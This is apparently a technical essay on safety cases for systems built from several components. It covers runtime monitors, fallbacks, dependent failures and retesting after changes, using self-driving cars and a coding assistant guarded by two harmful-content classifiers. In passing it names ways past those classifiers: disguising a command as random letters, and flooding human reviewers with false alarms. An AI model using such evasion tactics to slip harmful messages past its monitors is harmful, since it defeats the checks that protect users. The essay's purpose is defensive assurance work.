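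For physical systems, Spotorno and colleagues propose a monitor that combines the size of the model's prediction errors, uncertainty about which model applies, and how long the signal lasts. They fit the alarm threshold to the largest errors in past data, but point out that a fitted threshold doesn't guarantee a false alarm rate. Waiting for a signal to persist reduces false alarms but delays real ones. At ten readings a second, requiring three high readings in a row adds 0.2 seconds. If each reading had an independent 1% chance of being falsely high, the chance of three given readings all being falsely high would be one in a million. In practice the readings may not be independent, because a single fault such as a dirty lens can affect all three.

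### What the fallback must be able to do

An alarm is useful only if the fallback can still keep the system safe when it takes over. Suppose a car is travelling at 4 metres per second towards a wall when the road becomes slippery, reducing the car's maximum deceleration from 1 to 0.6 metres per second squared. Braking to a stop now takes 13.3 metres. If the monitor takes 1.5 seconds to detect the change, the car travels another 6 metres before it brakes, so it can stop in time only if the change happens at least 19.3 metres from the wall. If the change could happen at 15 metres, the engineers have to limit the car to about 3.4 metres per second in advance. A faster monitor would allow a higher speed.

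The fallback must also work without the assumption that failed. If the laser sensor breaks, a backup controller that relies on it can't help. Spotorno and colleagues say that the safety benefit of a Simplex design, which switches to a simpler trusted controller, depends on what the monitor can detect, how quickly the system switches, what the fallback can do, and whether the main system and the fallback can fail from the same cause.

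The right fallback depends on what has failed. If the dry-road controller's assumption fails and the car is clearly inside the wet-road controller's region, the wet-road controller can take over. Outside both regions, the car needs a simpler fallback, such as slowing to a stop. Because detectors rarely identify the cause of an alarm, the fallback for a coverage gap has to be safe for every cause the engineers consider plausible. Stopping is not always safe, for example on a level crossing.

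Refusing a message is usually easy for the coding assistant, but stopping partway through a task may not be. If it is moving a company's backups and has deleted the old copies before writing the new ones, stopping in response to an alarm would leave the company with no backups. The assistant should therefore run the check before any step it can't undo, or write and verify the new copies before deleting the old ones.

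Human reviewers are a fallback with limited capacity. If 2% of the assistant's 100,000 daily messages were harmless Swahili, a detector with Feng and colleagues' 98.4% false alarm rate would send reviewers nearly 2,000 of them a day. The company needs to decide in advance what happens to messages that nobody has time to review. If the system lets them through, anyone who can trigger enough false alarms can get a harmful message past the monitor.

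## Making the safety case for the combination and revising it after changes

The company now has written domains, error counts, a combination rule and monitors, and someone has to decide whether they justify releasing the coding assistant. The usual document for such a decision is a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a documented, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. It contains claims, which are true-or-false statements about the system, and explains why the evidence supports them. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), safety cases began formally in the British nuclear industry in 1965, and engineers maintain one from the start of development until they retire the system.

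### The claims and their evidence

The top claim in the coding assistant's safety case is that at most 250 of every 10,000 harmful inputs get through. The company needs five kinds of claim to support it.

| Claim | Acceptable evidence | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Region: A misses at most a stated share of harmful chat | Labelled cases from the declared domain, with the policy, threshold and version | A miss rate without a description of the test cases |
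| Overlap: at most 8% of harmful mixed messages get past both classifiers | Both verdicts on the same mixed messages | A joint rate calculated from two separate rates |
| Gaps: the system recognises inputs outside every domain and handles them safely | Detection and false alarm rates on unfamiliar inputs, and a test of the fallback | A region defined as "everything else" |
| Dependence: no shared cause defeats both classifiers more often than the case allows | A list of what they share, joint error counts, and tests with deliberate faults | "Independent" justified only by different suppliers |
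| Integrated system: the assembled assistant meets the limits | Tests and attacks on the finished system | Test dates earlier than the date of assembly |

The safety case for a car with two controllers needs the same claims but different evidence. For each region, engineers can offer a proof, along with measurements showing that the real car behaves like the model. For the overlap, they have to show that every state has a command within the actuators' limits that satisfies both controllers.

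Salay and colleagues connect such claims with formulas, so that only the lowest ones depend directly on test results. Their example uses a detector that finds cars in laser scans. A self-driving car approaches a stopped car, and a crash requires the detector to miss the stopped car in at least 14 of up to 55 scans. The detector missed 5.2% of cars in ordinary scenes and 4.5% in crowded ones. Crowded scenes make up only about 4% of the total but contribute 89% of the calculated risk. Only 67 test scans were crowded, so the upper confidence limit on the miss rate is 11% for crowded scenes, compared with 6.7% for ordinary ones, and the chance of 14 misses rises steeply with the miss rate. Testing on more crowded scans would therefore strengthen this safety case far more than testing on more ordinary ones.

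The calculation also assumes that misses in successive scans are independent. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it. If the detector missed a car either in every scan or in none, an 11% miss rate would mean an 11% chance of a dangerous sequence, not the 0.2% they calculated. A safety case may therefore need a claim about how errors depend on each other even within a single component.

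Developers could supply their part of the safety case with the component. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, report that developers of the most advanced AI models don't currently offer customers such component safety cases. The researchers tried adapting a safety case published by Google DeepMind for use by a fictional robot maker that wanted an AI agent to write its product code. They had to withdraw the case's justification for oversight because it assumed the developer's own environment and so did not carry over to a customer's.

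### Local models with declared domains

The company's case organizes evidence by region. Spotorno and colleagues argue that the system itself should also be divided by region if a finite set of locally valid models can cover its operating conditions. If one model covers all conditions, updating it for icy roads may also change its predictions for dry roads, because both use the same parameters. Engineers may then have to repeat the dry-road tests. Spotorno and colleagues cite experiments in which forecasting models trained on a series of datasets became much worse on the earlier ones, though they say this is avoidable. They add that making a model larger doesn't show where it stops being valid.

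HYDRA, their reference architecture, has a library of models called specialists. Each specialist covers one declared domain, and its developers freeze it after validation. A program called the Governor uses recent observations to give each specialist k a weight πₖ. The weights add up to 1, and the output is

ŷ = Σₖ πₖ Sₖ(x),

where Sₖ(x) is the specialist's prediction. If one weight is 1, the Governor has simply selected a specialist. A coverage-gap monitor rejects situations that no specialist explains well, so that a fallback can take over.

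The approach depends on what Spotorno and colleagues call the Local Compressibility Condition. It requires a practical number of specialists, each of limited size, to meet an error limit on new data from their own domains and together cover the operational design domain. The condition fails if the errors stay too high or the library keeps growing. Developers may add a specialist only if the existing library exceeds the error limit on held-out data, the candidate meets it, and the improvement is larger than a margin they set in advance. The candidate must also pass interface tests and regression tests, which check that existing functions still work. After adding the specialist, developers test the Governor and the monitor again.

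Freezing the specialists leaves the Governor as a possible weak point. Suppose a dry-road specialist predicts a stopping distance of 20 metres and a wet-road specialist predicts 40. As the car's friction estimate falls from 0.55 to 0.50, the Governor shifts all the weight from the first to the second. An error of 0.01 in that estimate can change the combined prediction by 4 metres, even if neither specialist uses the estimate. With fixed weights, the combination is at most as sensitive to its input as the most sensitive specialist, whose sensitivity is L_max. If the weights change with the input, this limit rises to L_max + B × L_π, where B is the largest output and L_π measures how fast the weights can change.

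Switching raises the stability problem described earlier. If an error can grow by a factor of μ at each switch and shrinks at a rate α between switches, the average time between switches must exceed ln μ / α.

HYDRA is a proposal without test results. Spotorno and colleagues also leave open the effects of shared sensors, data and tools, the calibration of the monitor, and whether the fallback would take over so often that the system became useless. They list findings that would count against the proposal, such as the monitor accepting unfamiliar conditions. One test they propose is to replace a specialist and measure how much of the old evidence still holds.

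### The case for one system

The company could instead run 1,000 randomly chosen harmful inputs through the finished assistant and count how many get through. This test would need no declared domains, error correlations or assumptions about the router, because the count already includes any failures between components. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) similarly favours analysing the whole system, because safety depends on how filters, monitors, identity checks and incident response interact, which studying each one alone may not reveal. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured one such interaction in their stack of safeguards, which refused harmless prompts that each safeguard alone had let through.

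End-to-end testing requires a lot of driving when failures are rare. To show with 90% confidence that a car averages fewer than one collision per 100,000 km, engineers would have to drive about 230,000 km without a collision. Vaicenavicius and colleagues establish the same bound by combining separate estimates of how often objects appear on the road and how often the car misses one. If each estimate has 95% confidence, both hold with at least 90% confidence. Estimating how often objects appear could take as little as 300 km of driving, and estimating the miss rate could take about 3,000 test approaches without a miss. This method works only if the test approaches resemble those on the road. Vaicenavicius and colleagues also point out that, in principle, a change to most parts of the car means repeating the end-to-end test from the beginning.

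The advantage of a single adaptive model is that it has no internal boundaries. Road friction varies continuously, and one model can use data from dry and wet roads to predict braking on a damp one, where two specialists would both be near the edges of their domains. Likewise, with one classifier trained on chat, code and mixed messages, the company would have no conflicting verdicts to resolve. A model that updates itself from incoming data can also follow gradual changes such as brake wear, which would make a frozen model out of date. Mo and colleagues' results support using one model, since their single guard classified conversations as accurately as five specialists with a router.

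Spotorno and colleagues accept that an adaptive model is attractive when conditions change gradually and storage is limited, and that a fixed general model may be preferable if engineers already have a reliable safety controller to back it up. They object that every update to an adaptive model produces a model that nobody has tested, and that errors in the updates can accumulate.

The strength of that objection depends on how hard it is to repeat the tests. The company can quickly run a few thousand saved messages through a text classifier, so it could retest a single model after every planned update and would gain little from frozen components. A carmaker can't repeat thousands of braking tests so easily. In either case, the company still needs results for each region, because a single model can also be weak on mixed messages. It also needs the end-to-end test, since no set of regional results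 covers the router.

### Dependent failures and freedom from interference

Functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, has standard terms for the dependence claim. Dependent failures include common-cause failures, such as two pumps stopping because of the same flood, and cascading failures, in which one component's failure makes another fail. Freedom from interference is the absence of cascading failures that could violate a safety requirement.

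Two components can be free from interference without being independent. Suppose classifier A sometimes uses up the server's memory, which makes classifier B time out, and the software treats B's missing verdict as "harmless". The company can prevent this cascading failure by giving each classifier its own memory and blocking any message that is missing a verdict. But both classifiers will still miss a command disguised as random letters, which is a common-cause failure.

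In a dependent-failure analysis, engineers list everything the components share, work out how each shared item could make them fail together, and add a safeguard or show that the failure is rare enough. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019) gives the example of two neural networks that use the same camera. For the two classifiers, the list would include the program that extracts the text, the server, the sources of training data and the policy. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) notes that engineers can make redundant models more diverse by varying the kind of model or the training data. Using different suppliers made little difference to the correlation between Yang's judges, so the company should still measure how often its classifiers err together.

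Part 9 of the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 (ISO, 2018) covers dependent failures, the conditions under which components can coexist, and decomposition, in which engineers divide a strict safety requirement among redundant components. Spotorno and colleagues stress that decomposition requires evidence of sufficient independence, which separate frozen models don't provide by themselves. The next edition is still a working draft, and its scope still includes dependent failures.

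IEC 61508, the general functional-safety standard, is closer to a new edition. The published edition dates from 2010, voting on its replacement closed on 13 November 2026, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. In the new edition (IEC, 2026), Part 2 introduces requirements on common-cause failures, and Part 3 adds requirements on regression testing and moves the analysis of software failures to the architecture design stage. The 2025 draft of Part 3 (IEC, 2025) also has an annex on using separation in memory and time to keep programs on one computer from interfering with each other. This separation would help with the memory fault but not with the disguised command.

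The draft scope of Part 1, in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, divides AI software into classes and applies the standard directly to class I. For class II, developers must also meet the requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440, a specification on AI and functional safety. That specification is unfinished, and comments on the draft of its third part closed in April 2026. The published document is a technical report from ISO/IEC (2024), which describes risks and methods for using AI in safety functions and for using conventional safety functions to guard AI-controlled equipment. Developers can already use the standards' vocabulary and procedures for learned classifiers, but they have to justify their own limit on correlated errors.

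### Which results lapse after a change

A change rarely invalidates the whole safety case. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) describes a method that marks each element of a case as "reuse", "recheck" or "revise". To use this method, the company has to record what every result depends on.

When one of two combined filters is updated, retesting it alone is not enough, even if it still meets its interface contract. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* suggests that a component may need only local retesting in that case, but a local test would not detect a change in how many messages both filters miss. Suppose B's contract allows it to miss 25% of harmful mixed messages, and it misses 100 of the 400, including 50 of the 80 that A misses. A new version could also miss 100, but include all 80 that A misses. B's own test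 would show no change, while the joint miss rate would rise from 12.5% to 20%.

| Change | Results that lapse | Smallest retest |
|---|---|---|
| New version of a component | Its error rates, its joint errors with others, and the calibration of its scores | Run it on every region it serves, compare verdicts in the overlap, then test the assembled system |
| Threshold | Its error rates and joint errors | Recalculate from saved scores, using new cases if the old ones helped set the threshold |
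| Policy | Every label that the new policy changes, and the rates based on it | Relabel those cases and recalculate; rerun any component that reads the policy |
| Traffic mix | The overall miss rate and the monitors' alarm thresholds | Measure the new shares and recalculate; collect new cases if messages within a region have changed |
| Served model version | The same as for a new component, for every component that uses the model | Rerun saved cases on all of those components |
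| Router or order of components | Routing errors and results for the assembled system | Test the assembled system again |

The threshold and policy retests take little work only if the company has kept the score, verdict and version for every test case. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes automatically regenerating evidence that takes little effort to produce and leaving high-impact claims to people. Lee and colleagues point out that a system's owner often can't freeze a model that another company maintains, so the safety case also needs a way to detect when that model is updated.

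### A new version of classifier B

Suppose B's developer trains version 2 on the 400 harmful mixed messages. The company then collects another 400 from different sources for testing and confirms that the developer did not train on the other test sets.

| Result | What the company does | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses by A on 1,000 harmful chat messages | Reuses the result | 20 | 20 |
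| Misses by B on 1,000 harmful commands | Runs version 2 | 30 | 34 |
| Harmful mixed messages, of 400, that both miss | Runs both on new messages | 50 | 20 |
| Harmless mixed messages, of 1,000, that either stops | Runs version 2, reuses A's verdicts | 78 | 91 |

On commands, version 2 misses 12 messages that version 1 caught and catches 8 that version 1 missed, a difference that could easily be chance. On the new mixed messages, A misses 82 and B misses 36. Twenty of these are missed by both, which is within the company's limit of 22. If there are 1,000 harmless mixed messages for every harmful one, then among 400 harmful and 400,000 harmless messages, the new version stops 30 more harmful ones and about 5,200 more harmless ones. The company also has to measure version 2's false alarms on harmless commands.

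The estimated overall miss rate is now

0.70 × 2% + 0.26 × 3.4% + 0.04 × 5% ≈ 2.48%,

or 248 per 10,000. Then the company runs the same 400 messages through the assembled assistant, and 23 get through instead of 20. The router had sent three of them only to A, which missed them, although B would have caught them. The router has not changed, but its mistakes cost more now that B catches more of what A misses. With 23 misses, the mixed region exceeds its limit and the overall estimate rises to 2.51%. The company changes the router to send any message containing a command to both classifiers, and repeats the assembled test with new messages because it used the old ones to find the fault.

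If that test gives 20 misses again, the overall estimate of 2.48% still depends on the assumption that mixed messages make up 4% of harmful inputs. Barrett and colleagues ask developers to identify such simplifications and show that each is accurate enough for the decision. The estimate passes 2.5% when the mixed share reaches about 4.6%, so the company should record that share as the point at which the claim no longer holds.

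Sampling error is a larger problem. By Vaicenavicius and colleagues' rule for adding up uncertainty, if three upper limits each have 98.3% confidence, all three hold at once with at least 95% confidence. Those limits are about 3.2% for chat, 4.8% for commands and 7.9% for mixed messages, and together they allow an overall miss rate of up to 3.8%. The company has therefore shown that the mixed region meets its limit, but not that the whole assistant does. If a better version of A missed only 1% of 10,000 chat messages, the overall upper limit would fall to about 2.4%. Without such an improvement, the company can claim with 95% confidence only that no more than 380 of every 10,000 harmful inputs get through, and the system's owner has to decide whether to release the assistant on that basis.
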